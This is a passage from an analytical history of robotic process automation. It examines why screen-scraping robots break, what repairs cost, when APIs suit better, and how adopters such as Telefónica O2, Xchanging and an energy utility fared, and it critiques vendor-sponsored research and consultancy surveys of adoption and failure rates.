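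Pop-ups caused about 5 percent of the breakages. The accounting system might display a reminder that its licence will soon expire, which a clerk closes without thinking. A robot with no rule for the reminder may be unable to reach the form behind it. Builders can add rules for the pop-ups they know about, but Mathur and colleagues point out that there are far too many to predict. Ordinary robots only followed their rules, although O'Reilly claimed that RPA used machine learning to adapt to such surprises.

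Slow loading is harder to diagnose, because the same robot may work one day and fail the next. If it types before the form is ready, the first characters may disappear. A builder can add a fixed pause, but this wastes time when the page loads quickly and may be too short when it loads slowly. The builder can instead tell the robot to wait until a particular box appears, but that can fail too. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel website with a menu for each child's age. After a script has chosen the first child's age, that menu may stay on the screen for a moment while the second one opens. The script then finds "7 years old" in the old menu, which disappears before the click.

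An expired password stops every robot that uses the account at the login page. Repeated login attempts may also lock the account. The repair takes minutes once somebody notices, but if an unattended robot fails in the evening, its queue may remain unprocessed until morning.

### Faults that enter wrong data

A robot does more damage when it keeps running, enters wrong data and reports success than when it stops, because stopping draws attention to the problem. A new document layout can cause either failure. Suppose a supplier adds a column to its invoice spreadsheet. The robot stops if the cell it reads the total from is now empty, but carries on if that cell contains the amount before tax, which is also a valid number. The comparison with the order should catch this error. But if the robot reads the delivery date as the invoice date, no later step in our example would reveal the mistake.

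Selectors based on position carry a similar risk. In Hammoudi's example, developers remove the "Full Name" box from a form. A test script that identifies "Male" by its position among the form's elements now selects "Female", because every later element has moved up by one. The test stops a few steps later, when an expected warning does not appear. Tests include such checks because they are meant to find faults, whereas a robot has only the checks its builder thought to add. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on an alternative to RPA, also warns that reordering buttons or relabelling menus can break a script silently.

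A changed business rule can cause errors even if every screen stays the same. Suppose the firm requires a manager to approve any invoice above £5,000, then lowers the limit to £2,000. The finance director tells the clerks by email, but nobody edits the flowchart. The robot keeps passing £4,000 invoices without a manager's approval, and its log shows no faults. Someone therefore has to keep track of which robots apply which rules.

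Robots also repeat their mistakes. A clerk who misreads one invoice will probably read the next correctly. The robot in the earlier example completed 800 invoices a month, so a fault that went unnoticed for a week could affect about 185 of them.

Builders can make robots more tolerant of change, but the robots may then enter wrong data instead of stopping. Mathur and colleagues proposed that a script unable to find a list called "CitiesDropDown" should use the closest match, perhaps "CitiesList", and that a person should review each substitution afterwards. That is reasonable in testing, where a wrong guess spoils only a test. In accounts payable, a robot that cannot find the "Invoice date" box might type the invoice date into "Due date", and the firm might pay the supplier weeks early, before anyone reviews the log. For payments, a strict selector is usually safer, even though it stops the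 robot more often.

### How many repairs 200 robots might need

Repairs add up across a firm's robots. As a rough estimate, if each robot automates one procedure using four applications, each application has four releases a year, and each release has a 25 percent chance of breaking the robot, then each robot needs an average of 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 4 repairs a year. A firm with 200 such robots would need 800 repairs a year, or about three every working day.

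The 25 percent is the weakest of these assumptions, and research on testing gives only a wide range. Hammoudi's data imply about five breakages for every hundred times a test was run on a new version. That is probably too low for RPA, because many of those versions were small updates, while a quarterly release may combine dozens of changes. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate on public websites, using 120 scripts based on tasks that people had recorded in 2023. By late 2024 all of the scripts failed. The researchers repaired every one, and about six months later 98 had failed again. At a steady rate, about 57 percent would fail every three months. This is probably too high for office software, since popular websites change constantly and the researchers chose the longest task on each site.

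| Chance that a release breaks a robot | Repairs per robot per year | Repairs per year for 200 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (from Hammoudi) | 0.8 | 160 |
| 25 percent (assumed) | 4 | 800 |
| 57 percent (from Zhang and colleagues) | 9 | about 1,800 |

If a repair takes half a day including testing, 800 repairs take 400 working days a year, or the time of nearly two full-time people. That is small compared with the savings if each of the 200 robots saves a third of a full-time job, as the one in the earlier example did. But somebody also has to do a robot's work while it is broken. If each failure stops a robot for two days, every robot is idle for eight working days a year. The firm must keep people who have the time and knowledge to enter invoices on those days, which makes it harder to cut jobs.

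The calculation assumes that every robot has its own copy of each selector, so sharing components could reduce the number of repairs. At the other extreme, if all 200 robots used the same four applications through the same shared actions, a quarter of the 16 releases a year would break something, and the firm would need four repairs instead of 800. A real firm would fall somewhere in between, because its robots use different applications and screens. Sharing also means that one fault can stop many robots at once, and that the firm should test every robot that uses a shared component after repairing it.

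More stable software would also reduce repairs, from 800 to 200 if there were one release a year instead of four. Fersht and Slaby's interviewees looked for processes whose applications would have no major changes for 12 to 18 months. A firm that tests its robots on a new release before installing it still has to make the repairs, but can make them before the robots stop. Testing first is harder with online software, which the supplier may update without asking.

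Better tools have not eliminated the problem. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura and Mehboob, 2026) reproduced 449 cases in four open-source projects where tests written with modern tools could no longer find part of a page. Repairs may be getting easier, though. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the error message and a screenshot for each of their 98 failures, and in 81 of them it suggested a fix that got the script past the failed step.

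### When to use the screen and when to use an API

Because RPA worked through the screen, it needed no built-in support from the other program. Almost every office application has a screen, including old ones with no other interface, so an office manager did not have to wait for an API.

Working through the screen also keeps useful safeguards in place. An accounting system may reject an invoice without a supplier number, or prevent a junior clerk from approving a payment. A robot that uses the same form with the same permissions is subject to the same checks, which a programmer may bypass by writing directly to the system's database. Fersht and Slaby also considered direct database links more likely than a robot to break when one of the systems changed.

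Designers make screens for people, who can usually cope with a renamed field or a new box. They may not know that robots use the screens too, so they have no reason to keep them the same or announce changes. A supplier that publishes an API knows that other programs depend on it, and will often keep the old version running for a time after introducing a new one. An API can also confirm that it has accepted an invoice or return a specific error, so the other program does not have to work out what happened from the screen.

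A suitable API is therefore usually better for a permanent, high-volume connection, especially if the application's screens change often or mistakes are expensive. A robot makes more sense for a temporary job, one too small to justify a developer's time, or an old system with stable screens and no API. An API doesn't solve every problem in this section, since its access keys can expire and it would not have stopped the firm from paying invoices under the old approval limit.

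Sipples recommended mixing methods on mainframes. Companies could use the screen for applications that were badly structured or whose screens did much of the checking, then move to APIs as they modernised the software. Blue Prism's customers could mix methods too in 2012, because Process Studio could also exchange data with databases and web services. The invoice robot could fetch an order through an API and type the invoice into an old accounting system that had no API.

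## The first deployments and the business case, 2010 to 2016

In October 2012 HfS Research, which follows the outsourcing industry, compared the cost of Blue Prism's robots with that of office workers. Fersht and Slaby wrote that an office worker cost $80,000 a year onshore and $30,000 offshore, and that a robot could do the same job for $15,000 or less. The blog post that launched their paper, *Greetings from Robotistan, outsourcing's cheapest new destination*, gave the example of a manager who needs ten more people to process orders for a new product. They would cost $800,000 in the United States or $300,000 in India, but robots in the manager's own office could do the work for $120,000.

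### The 2012 price comparison and its small print

By these figures, moving a job offshore saved $50,000, and replacing the offshore worker with a robot saved only another $15,000. A firm that had already sent its clerical work to India had therefore made most of the possible savings. The comparison also holds only if the robot does the whole job, and in HfS's own example it did not.

That example came from an outsourcing provider that checked whether citizens qualified for a government benefit. A person took 12 minutes per application and the robot took four. The robot handled 49 percent of the process at launch and 70 percent after four weeks of tuning. Suppose ten offshore workers had done this job for $300,000 a year. At 70 percent, robots would replace seven of them for $105,000, and the other three would still cost $90,000. The total of $195,000 is a saving of 35 percent, compared with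 50 percent in the headline comparison. At launch the saving would have been about 25 percent. Both estimates are generous, because the cases left to people are usually the slow ones. Still, the provider calculated that automating this one process repaid the initial investment within six months.

HfS's other example was a mobile phone company that had to move customers to a new handset within six months. Its IT department quoted $800,000 and 12 months for the software. The business unit built robots in time for $80,000. Ten robots, costing $100,000 a year in total, then replaced 45 offshore workers who had cost $1.35 million, and the company used some of the savings to bring 12 jobs back onshore. Each robot replaced 4.5 people, although Fersht and Slaby put the usual figure at 1.7. At that rate the company would have needed about 26 robots, but it would still have cut the cost by 80 percent.

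Fersht and Slaby were also quite specific about where robots would work. Their interviewees looked for processes with most of these features:

- The applications involved would have no major changes for 12 to 18 months.
- Employees had to use several separate systems to do the job.
- Analysts could break the work down into rules with no ambiguity.
- The work needed little human judgement and produced few exceptions.
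- The firm knew what the work cost when people did it.
- Volumes were high, although a rare but critical task could also qualify.

HfS declared RPA dead in 2019, but its first paper on the subject already contained most of the reasons firms would struggle to use it widely. Even the enthusiastic outsourcing provider expected to automate only 10 to 15 percent of its operations within two years. Readers could easily overlook that forecast beside the prospect of a robot that cost half as much as an Indian clerk. HfS had also studied only two adopters, whom its blog post called "true believers", yet Fersht and Slaby considered them "a fair and realistic sample" of what firms could achieve.

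### Telefónica O2's back office

The best-documented early adopter is Telefónica O2. It may also be HfS's unnamed phone company, since both used Blue Prism to process SIM card replacements and had IT departments that preferred workflow software.

O2 began sending back-office work to India in 2004. By 2009 it had 375 people there and 50 in Britain, according to Lacity and colleagues. Indian wages were rising, and the outsourcing provider charged mainly by the hour, so it had little reason to make the work more efficient. Butterfield, the head of the back office, wanted to halve the staff, the response time and the number of calls from customers whose requests had gone wrong.

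O2 started by getting rid of unnecessary work. For years its staff had checked hundreds of thousands of orders to make sure they had gone out, and O2 abolished the check because the ordering process had become 99.99 percent accurate. Lacity and colleagues attribute a ten percent cut in headcount to this kind of elimination and simplification rather than to the robots. O2's approach was a modest version of what Hammer had recommended twenty years earlier.

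In the two-week trial in 2010, Blue Prism's consultants set up a robot to replace SIM cards and add credits to customers' accounts. The robot worked so fast that O2's fraud team went looking for an intruder. Butterfield, who had not told the IT department about the trial, nearly lost his job. The IT department's workflow software could handle the SIM replacements too, so O2 chose between them on financial return. It forecast that RPA would bring a net benefit of nearly £1 million over three years, with ten processes paying for themselves in ten months. It forecast no net benefit from the workflow software after three years.

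O2 invited its Indian provider to build the robots and share the savings. The provider spent six months investigating and declined, because its business relied on selling cheap labour. O2 therefore trained two of its own back-office staff, who could work almost independently after about 12 weeks.

The first 20 robots ran at between a third and half the speed of the people they were replacing, partly because their servers were in Glasgow while O2's main systems were in London and Slough. O2 needed about 16 weeks to fix this. Later, when the number of robots had quadrupled, the machine that coordinated them failed. O2 also had to write extra rules for situations that clerks had handled without instructions. For example, when excited customers ordered the same new iPhone several times, a robot sent them several phones.

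By April 2015 a team of three developers had automated 15 core processes at O2, and more than 160 robots were handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35 percent of the back office's total. Some requests that had taken days now took minutes, and calls from customers chasing a request had fallen by more than 80 percent. By the end of 2016 the robots' workload had doubled to over a million transactions a month (Lacity and Willcocks, *Smart Service Automation*, 2017).

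But O2 did not automate its small jobs. In 2010 it had more than 60 core processes, made up of about 400 sub-processes, many of which took less than half of one person's time. Butterfield would automate a process only if it saved at least three full-time equivalents, and he expected that people would probably always do the smallest ones. At O2, RPA was therefore not worthwhile for much of what Geary, of Blue Prism, described as its market, the "long tail" of processes that were not worth an IT project.

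The effect on jobs depends on the baseline. In 2015 the Indian provider had about 250 people on O2's remaining back-office work, 125 fewer than in 2009. Lacity and colleagues estimate that O2's growth would have required nearly 500 people without automation, which doubles the reduction to about 250. The provider also handled O2's emails and web chats, and had about 900 people working for O2 in total.

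### How much O2 spent and saved

Published accounts of O2's savings mix forecasts with results. Computer Weekly's *O2 automation cuts offshore dependence and saves millions* appeared when O2 had automated only four processes and had not yet saved the millions it expected to. SSON's *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%*, from a trade network for managers of shared office services, says O2 reported £950,000 in net benefits over three years. This figure is probably the "nearly £1 million" that Lacity and colleagues give as a forecast. SSON's *The ABC of RPA*, which advertises a talk by Butterfield, gives a first-year result instead.

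| Figure | Forecast or result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ten processes pay back in 10 months | Forecast after the trial | Lacity and colleagues |
| Net benefit of nearly £1 million over three years | Forecast after the trial | Lacity and colleagues |
| Benefit of over £500,000 in the first year | Claimed result | SSON |
| Payback in 12 months, three-year return of 650 to 800 percent | Claimed result, April 2015 | Lacity and colleagues |
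| Savings of "two, three, or four million" | Butterfield's rough figure, 2015 | Lacity and colleagues |

Lacity and colleagues do not state what O2 spent, but we can estimate it from their figures. Return on investment is normally the net benefit divided by the outlay. If O2 gained £1 million net and earned 650 to 800 percent, it spent between £125,000 (£1 million ÷ 8) and about £154,000 (£1 million ÷ 6.5) over three years. That would be less than £1,000 for each of its 160 robots over the whole period, whereas the phone company HfS described paid $10,000 per robot every year.

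The £1 million forecast and the 650 to 800 percent return therefore cannot both describe the 160 robots of 2015. The forecast belongs to the original plan for ten processes. If the net benefit was instead £2 million to £4 million, in line with Butterfield's rough figure, the implied outlay rises to between £250,000 and £615,000, or about £1,600 to £3,800 per robot over three years. That is still low, partly because O2 added its robots gradually, but the return calculation may also have left out some costs.

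One likely omission is the pay of the people who built the robots. According to Lacity and colleagues, O2 counted the workflow software's IT developers as a cost, but reassigning back-office staff to RPA had "zero effect" on the budget. Suppose the two people O2 first trained each cost £40,000 a year, or £240,000 together over three years. Adding this to the implied outlay for the original plan reduces the net benefit to about £760,000 and the return to about 200 percent. O2 would have paid these people anyway, so it did avoid the expense of hiring developers. But they came from the team that improved processes, the same kind of work that had cut headcount by a tenth, and building robots took time they could have spent on that work. RPA would still have beaten the workflow software's forecast of zero, though by less than O2's comparison suggested.

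The payback period is also hard to reconcile with the return. A project that repays its cost in 12 months and keeps saving at the same rate earns 200 percent over three years, so savings must grow a lot after the first year to reach 650 to 800 percent. They may well have done so at O2, which kept adding robots, but a firm that automated a few processes and stopped could not expect the same. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), a later journal version, gives the return in its abstract as up to 200 percent a year.

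### Xchanging and the energy utility

Xchanging, a British outsourcing provider, used robots mainly to process insurance paperwork for Lloyd's of London and other insurers. By June 2015 it had automated 14 processes with 27 robots and was saving 11 to 30 percent per process, according to *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015). Those savings are close to the 25 to 35 percent calculated above for HfS's partly automated process, and far below the savings at HfS's phone company. Xchanging had already spent 13 years improving its insurance work and had moved some of it offshore, so less waste was left to remove.

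One of Xchanging's robots, which the staff named Poppy, created the notes that brokers use to submit insurance premiums. It processed 25 notes in five minutes, compared with just over two hours for a person. A person still had to put each broker's data into a standard template first, and the five minutes probably do not include this. The robots completed 93 percent of their cases unaided, above the original target of 80 percent. Xchanging made nobody redundant and moved people to other work.

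The Xchanging figures became more impressive when the researchers repeated them. Their 2015 summary table lists the monthly volume as "120,000 cases??", but elsewhere in the paper the project's leader puts it at about 70,000. In their 2017 account, Lacity and Willcocks give 120,000 without the question marks and report an average saving of 30 percent, which was the top of the original range.

The largest early deployment was at a European energy supplier, which Lacity, Willcocks and Craig's *Mature Capabilities in the Energy Sector* (2015) describes without naming. The 2017 account names NPower and gives almost the same figures. The company first tried RPA in about 2005, lost interest, and began again in 2008 with ten robots. It had 85 by 2012 and licensed 300 by 2014. These did the work of about 600 people, processing a million transactions a month and handling roughly a quarter of back-office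 tasks. Two people supervised them from a control room.

One job was to correct implausible meter readings, such as a reading lower than the previous quarter's. Between 25 and 30 people had done this by hand. The robots took over the cases with clear rules and passed the rest to staff, and the company planned to cut the number of people needed by about 60 percent. It expected a new company-wide software system to make these robots unnecessary, but the system left so many manual steps that the company brought the robots back.

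The utility's financial results are harder to interpret. The researchers report that the average project achieved a "200 percent reduction in costs", which is impossible, since a cost cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Elsewhere they call the figure a return on investment within one year, but a project with that return would pay for itself in about four months, and they put the typical payback period at 12. The company also required a forecast of at least 200 percent before approving a project, so the reported figure may be what managers promised rather than what they achieved.

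The utility's repeat purchases are better evidence than its stated return that the robots saved money. After using robots for several years and learning what they cost to run, the company bought hundreds more. Managers are unlikely to go from 10 robots to 85 and then to 300 if the first ones lose money, though the purchases don't show how much the company saved.

None of these companies told the researchers that it had laid off its own staff because of RPA. In their 2016 lecture *Service Automation*, Lacity and Willcocks (2016) listed layoffs, which they had not found, among the "myths". But that finding covers only the adopters' employees. O2 needed a few hundred fewer people at its Indian provider, and the utility moved 5 to 10 percent of its back-office work from providers in India to robots in its home country.

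### Blue Prism's sponsorship and the choice of cases

Blue Prism was the launch sponsor of the London School of Economics (LSE) research on O2, Xchanging and the utility, as the researchers acknowledged in all four of their 2015 working papers. They described their aim as objective research for sceptical buyers, but also said they opened the O2 paper with its results "to convince potential RPA adopters of the business value achievable". Blue Prism's managers comment throughout the papers, and the Xchanging paper reprints Blue Prism's model of how a customer should progress.

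Sponsorship does not make the results false, and the researchers also reported O2's slow robots and duplicate iPhones, and Butterfield's rating of 5.5 out of 7 for his own programme. Geary was at times more modest than the analysts. In January 2015 he told the LSE team that Blue Prism aimed to be "cost neutral at worst" compared with offshore labour, rather than cheaper, with faster and more accurate work. In the same interview, however, he appears to have made the sales claim that a robot could cost a third as much as an offshore worker.

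The selection of companies probably did more than any single figure to make RPA look good. O2 and the utility each had several years' experience and enough volume to keep hundreds of robots busy, and Xchanging had experts in process improvement. All three rejected processes that did not suit the software. Willcocks and colleagues wrote in October 2015 that once firms had piloted and adopted RPA, "all report greatly expanded RPA usage". That could be true of the firms they studied, but a firm that gave up after its pilot would not count as an adopter. Butterfield (2015) had a less selective view of the field. He wrote in *RPA* in April 2015, the month the O2 study came out, that he had seen as many new RPA ventures fail as succeed, and he attributed the difference mainly to whether the IT department supported them.

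Blue Prism floated on the London Stock Exchange's junior market in March 2016. It was worth about £48.5 million and had more than 74 customers, according to Jameson Legal's *Olswang advises Robotics Process Automation software company Blue Prism on AIM IPO* (2016). That was a small customer base for a 15-year-old company whose customers could supposedly earn back several times their money. In an interview for Outsourcing Journal's *The IT Function and RPA*, Willcocks called the take-up "surprisingly slow" given the benefits his team had found, but said it was accelerating dramatically during 2016.

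## The attempt to scale up, 2016 to 2022

Willcocks was right that interest in RPA was accelerating in 2016, but most firms that tried it stopped at a handful of robots. Much of the evidence for this comes from Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm that helped clients install robots and would have benefited from wider adoption.

### Deloitte's surveys

Deloitte surveyed managers about automation almost every year. The table shows how many of their organisations had started automating and how many had more than 50 robots (from 2019, more than 50 "automations", meaning automated procedures).

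| Survey | Respondents | Had started | More than 50 robots or automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 143 | 45 percent | 0 percent |
| 2017 | 424 | 53 percent | 3 percent |
| 2018 | over 500 | – | 4 percent |
| 2019 | 523 | 58 percent | 8 percent |
| 2020 | 441 | 73 percent | 13 percent |
| 2022 | 479 | 71 percent | 13 percent |

Most of the firms counted as having "started" had done little with RPA. The 53 percent in Deloitte's 2017 survey, *The robots are ready. Are you?*, includes 30 percent that had only investigated RPA or built a proof of value, with five robots at most. Another 12 percent had run a pilot with 6 to 10 robots, 8 percent had 11 to 50, and 3 percent had more. Without that first group, the share is 23 percent in 2017 and 22 percent in 2016, so nearly all the growth that year came from firms that were still exploring RPA. Deloitte was "surprised that so few have scaled",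 but still expected near-universal adoption within five years.

Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* called the rise to 4 percent in 2018 negligible. The share doubled in 2019, but some of that increase may come from a change in definition, because Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* counted automations instead of robots. O2, with 160 robots and 15 core processes, would have been far above the 2018 threshold and far below the 2019 one. A firm whose robots each ran several small procedures could have missed the 2018 threshold and met the 2019 one. Deloitte nevertheless treats the figures as a single series.

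A high robot count can also be a sign of poor planning. Deloitte's 2017 report describes a retail bank where about 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed about 500 robots for the same work. The competitor had planned its robots less well, but its robot count would make it look more than three times as advanced.

In 2020, Deloitte put the share at 13 percent, and two-thirds of business leaders said they had used automation to respond to the pandemic. Deloitte's earlier forecast that 72 percent of organisations would have started by 2020 appeared almost exactly right, but by then the question covered machine learning and language processing as well as robots.

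*Companies turn to automation to enable remote working* reports that the share at scale was still 13 percent in the 2022 survey. This may not indicate a plateau, because the sample had changed. Respondents from the Americas made up 21 percent of the sample in 2020 (Deloitte, 2020) and 47 percent in 2022, according to Deloitte's description of its method. Deloitte also reported that 74 percent of respondents in 2022 were implementing RPA but only 71 percent were using any automation, so the two figures must have different bases. Either way, about a quarter of the organisations had not adopted RPA five years after Deloitte predicted that nearly all would.

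The true shares across all firms were probably lower. A fifth of the 2020 respondents were heads of automation, a job that exists only at firms that already take automation seriously.

### Why satisfied firms stayed small

In 2018, 95 percent of the organisations that had implemented RPA told Deloitte that it had improved productivity, 93 percent that it had improved compliance, and 81 percent that it had lowered costs. These results are compatible with the finding that 4 percent had scaled up, because that figure is a share of all the organisations surveyed, including those that had not implemented RPA.

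The second group could be tiny. In 2017 only 32 of the 424 respondents answered the questions about benefits, so the 86 percent who said that productivity had met or exceeded their expectations were about 28 people. The most ambitious figure in the report, an average target of having robots provide 52 percent of capacity, came from the roughly 13 respondents with more than 50 robots. As in the LSE research, firms that had given up after a pilot were probably not counted.

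"Improved productivity" is also an easy standard to meet. The insurer AXA said that 13 robots had saved 18,000 hours of work and nearly $200,000, according to TechHQ's *RPA is all the rage*. Those hours equal about ten full-time jobs, so a manager there could truthfully have reported a success to Deloitte with far fewer than 50 robots. Some benefits do not depend on saving jobs. NHS England describes robots that offer a cancelled hospital appointment to another patient within moments, which shortens the wait for treatment.

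Larger programmes could work well too. Deloitte automated 50 accounting and reporting processes for a European bank and says this freed 25 percent of the involved teams' capacity in the first year. But in the 2017 survey, 63 percent of those who had implemented RPA said it had taken longer than they expected, and 37 percent said it had cost more. The average payback period was 11.5 months, while firms still at the pilot stage expected 9.3 months. That is still a quick return, so slow payback does not explain why so few firms went further.

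The modest size of the potential gain may explain more. Deloitte estimated that a company with $20 billion in revenue and 50,000 employees could gain over $30 million a year by automating 20 percent of its suitable work, which is about $600 per employee, or 0.15 percent of revenue. That would be worthwhile for a finance department, but Deloitte also told firms that they needed the backing of top management and a company-wide transformation programme to achieve it. Chief executives can run only a few such programmes, and they could expect to gain more from many of the alternatives.

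Firms' reasons for using robots were also changing. Computer Weekly's *Robots in the workplace supported by 81% of business chiefs* reports that only 5 percent of businesses in the 2018 survey used RPA to reduce costs, down from 21 percent a year earlier. The 5 percent presumably named cost reduction as their main aim, since 81 percent of those with robots said that costs had fallen. A firm that wants better compliance can stop once it has automated the few procedures that worry its auditors, so it has less reason to keep adding robots than a firm trying to shrink its payroll.

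### Where the 30 to 50 percent failure rate came from

Critics of RPA often repeat that 30 to 50 percent of projects fail. The figure comes from EY, another large consulting firm, which wrote in a guide to common mistakes that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail".

EY doesn't say how many projects its figure is based on, what period it covers or how it defines failure. It was describing its own experience in 20 countries, where companies often called it in because their first attempt had gone wrong, so it would have seen more failures than most firms. It was also advertising its help in avoiding them. The figure is only for first projects, some of which may have succeeded on a second try. In the same passage, EY writes that the failures are not "a reflection of the technology" and that many deployments succeed.

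Others dropped these qualifications when they repeated the figure. In May 2017 HFS Research's *Gartner* cited EY correctly, as evidence against a more optimistic claim. By 2020 TechHQ was presenting EY's impression as a research finding by HFS. It left out the word "initial" and added that the projects failed "entirely" because their returns fell short of expectations.

EY's list of mistakes is more useful than its percentage. A simple robot should take two to four weeks to build. If the firm requires the paperwork of a conventional software project, lets barely trained staff build the pilot, and tries to automate the awkward last 30 percent of the process, the job can take four or five times as long. EY also noticed that staff whose work a robot had taken over would "drift off" to other tasks unless managers reorganised the department. When that happened, the planned savings failed to appear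 and nobody approved the next phase.

### HFS and the death of RPA

HFS Research had introduced many readers to RPA with its 2012 price comparison, but by 2017 it was attacking the hype. An analyst at Gartner, a larger research firm, had said that 96 percent of clients were getting real value from RPA. HFS called this ridiculous and estimated that about half of projects were making progress. It then interviewed companies that used RPA and published the results as *136 enterprise RPA users have spoken and 58% are positive*. Companies that bought RPA through outsourcing firms were similarly lukewarm, rating their providers 3.6 out of 5 in Everest Group research that GSA UK reported in 2017.

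HFS Research's best-known figure came two years later, in *With 44% dissatisfaction, it's time to get real* (2019), which draws on a survey of 355 operations leaders. The consulting firm KPMG supported the survey, in which 56 percent reported a positive experience of process automation and robotics. The 44 percent in the title is everyone else, and may include people with no strong opinion. The fall from 58 to 56 percent doesn't mean much either, since a sample of 136 has a margin of error of about eight points. It is more telling that process automation had the lowest satisfaction of all the initiatives in the survey, and that most adopters had never reached ten robots. HFS's chief executive, Phil Fersht, said the unhappiest customers he met had bought far more licences than they could use.

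HFS Research's *RPA is dead. Long live Integrated Automation Platforms* (April 2019) reported a survey of 590 leaders of large companies in which only 13 percent of RPA adopters had "scaled up and industrialized". In Deloitte's survey the following month, 58 percent of respondents had started and 8 percent had reached scale, or about 14 percent of those that had started. The two firms defined scale differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes the HFS figure more credible.

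HFS complained that companies were using robots on piecemeal tasks without changing the underlying processes. Most of the robots were attended, and each saved a fraction of a job, "rarely enough to justify entire headcount elimination". HFS wanted firms to combine RPA with artificial intelligence and data analysis and to change their processes at the same time. Hammer had given much the same advice in 1990, apart from the AI.

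The consultancy ISG, which advised companies on RPA, replied with *Dewey Defeats Truman* (2019), named after a newspaper headline that announced the wrong winner of the 1948 American presidential election. ISG pointed out that more than 70 percent of companies were just starting, that more than 90 percent of users said RPA had helped them meet or exceed their goals, and that investors valued the leading vendors in the billions. The first point is fair, since firms that have just started cannot have scaled up yet. The user figure has the same weakness as Deloitte's satisfaction figures. The valuations show what investors expected, which was part of what HFS was disputing.

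Forrester took a position in between. Its *UiPath Layoffs Have Little To Do With The RPA Market* argued that RPA had a significant role to play, but that some of the vendors' growth was "fake growth" paid for with investors' money. Forrester (2019) also found that the vast majority of clients were struggling to scale up, which it blamed on weak business cases, poor governance and disagreements within the clients' firms.

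HFS had commercial ties to several sides of this argument. In its obituary for RPA, it acknowledged that Blue Prism had supported the 2012 paper. KPMG, which supported the satisfaction survey, sold RPA services, and HFS Research's *HFS Top 10 RPA Service Providers 2018* (2018) appeared in an edition for KPMG. A few weeks before declaring RPA dead, HFS published *Is the Big 3 RPA stranglehold about to be challenged?* (2019), an admiring account of AntWorks, which sold the kind of integrated platform that HFS would soon recommend. The account followed a briefing that AntWorks held in the Maldives. The recommendation deserves more suspicion than the survey, though none of this shows that anyone bought HFS's conclusion.

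Seven months after the obituary, Blue Prism supported another HFS paper, *The New RPA Manifesto* (Fersht, Christopher and colleagues, 2019), which drew on a meeting that included Willcocks, Butterfield and Blue Prism's Pat Geary. The paper concluded that RPA "really does work well" on rule-based processes with structured data. It also acknowledged that most deployments had barely more than five robots, and that the industry had switched from talking about eliminating roles to talking about "value addition" to make conversations easier.

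HFS Research's *RPA died. Get over it* (2020) explained that the RPA it had declared dead was the version "hyped up to create hockey-stick growth excitement for investors". HFS claimed vindication in *HFS' "RPA is dead" prophecy comes true* (2023), after UiPath dropped its slogan of a robot for every employee. The same article notes that UiPath had reached $1 billion in revenue by selling RPA. Anyone who took the 2019 headline to mean that companies would stop buying robots was badly misled, although HFS was right about how few companies had scaled up their use.

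### A hospital and a business supplier

Surveys can show that firms stopped at a few robots, but not how they decided to. In *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) describe two organisations that spent over a year on RPA pilots and then declined to go further. They chose these cases from a larger set of interviews to show the limits of RPA before proposing an AI system to replace it. The selection is therefore biased towards problems with RPA, the opposite of the bias towards success in the LSE's cases.

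The hospital wanted robots for its billing department, where staff check patients' insurance and submit claims. After about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars in spending, it had a robot that saved about one day of one person's time a week (0.2 FTE). The robot could handle only two narrow procedures, for one insurer and one department. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and changes to insurers' websites broke it. The hospital eventually built a special API to make the robot more reliable, although avoiding such work is a main reason to buy RPA. It also paid the vendor to monitor the robot, and its own managers still had to review the results.

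This project was too small. If a billing clerk costs $60,000 a year, the robot saved $12,000 a year, and those savings would take years to repay the development cost even without the vendor's fee. EY advised firms to look for savings of at least half a job in each process, and Butterfield had insisted on three jobs at O2.

The business supplier's case is more puzzling because its robot worked. The company had tens of thousands of customers, and its staff read their contracts and entered the details in an accounting system, which could take 40 minutes per contract. With the robot, five people did work that had taken 20. Setting it up took over 12 months, $150,000 for the vendor, $100,000 for consultants and the time of three employees. The robot was only 60 percent accurate when it went live, and it took another six months to reach 95 percent.

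On a rough estimate, the company still did well. If each employee costs $60,000 a year, the set-up cost was about $430,000, counting the three employees for a year, and having 15 fewer people would save $900,000 a year. The saving falls to $780,000 if the two people who had to monitor the robot full time were not among the remaining five. The project would then repay its set-up cost in about seven months of normal running, not counting licence renewals or the outside firm that checked batches of the robot's work. Wornow and colleagues do not say whether the other 15 people left or moved to other jobs, so the company may have saved less cash than this.

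The company nevertheless decided against automating anything else, because the implementation had been too painful. The same arithmetic suggests that the decision also made financial sense. The company had presumably started with one of its best candidates, and few procedures occupy 20 people. For a procedure that occupies four, the same three-quarters cut would save $180,000 a year, but two monitors would cost $120,000 of that. The remaining $60,000 would take about seven years to repay another $430,000 in set-up costs. Experience should make a second robot cheaper. If it halved both the set-up and monitoring costs, the payback period would fall to a little under two years, which is respectable but much slower than vendors had promised.

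The company also thought it could automate only about half of the other procedures it wanted to. It could not save money by checking less, because a single wrong invoice could cost it tens of thousands of dollars. A robot that gets 5 in 100 wrong is therefore a serious liability, even if it is right far more often than when it started.

### Upkeep and the bank with 2,000 robots

Estimates of upkeep that count only repairs can be too low. The supplier needed two monitors for a single procedure, about as many people as the earlier calculation allowed for repairing 200 robots, because the monitors also inspected the robot's output and added new invoice formats. Sharing components reduces inspection less than it reduces repairs, since every procedure has its own ways of going wrong.

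TechHQ cites a Forrester finding that robots break at least once a week at 45 percent of organisations. TechHQ got the EY figure wrong, so this one should be treated with caution, but it is plausible. At the four repairs per robot per year assumed earlier, a firm with 13 robots would need one repair a week. If most adopters had fewer than ten robots, either robots broke more often than that or Forrester had surveyed larger users. Joe Labbe, who favoured selling RPA as a managed service, commented on HFS Research's satisfaction article that customers celebrated a successful launch and then found, six months later, that the staff who had inherited the robots were overwhelmed by the support work.

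A firm could have many robots and still face these problems. Derek Miers, an analyst at Gartner, told a conference about a bank in Southeast Asia that had put 2,000 robots on its employees' desktops, forty times Deloitte's threshold for scale. TechHQ reports that the bank had kept no record of which robots served which processes, which made them as hard to manage as office macros. The bank could no longer safely update its own software because, as Miers put it, nobody knew "which part of the bank is going to stop working on Monday morning".

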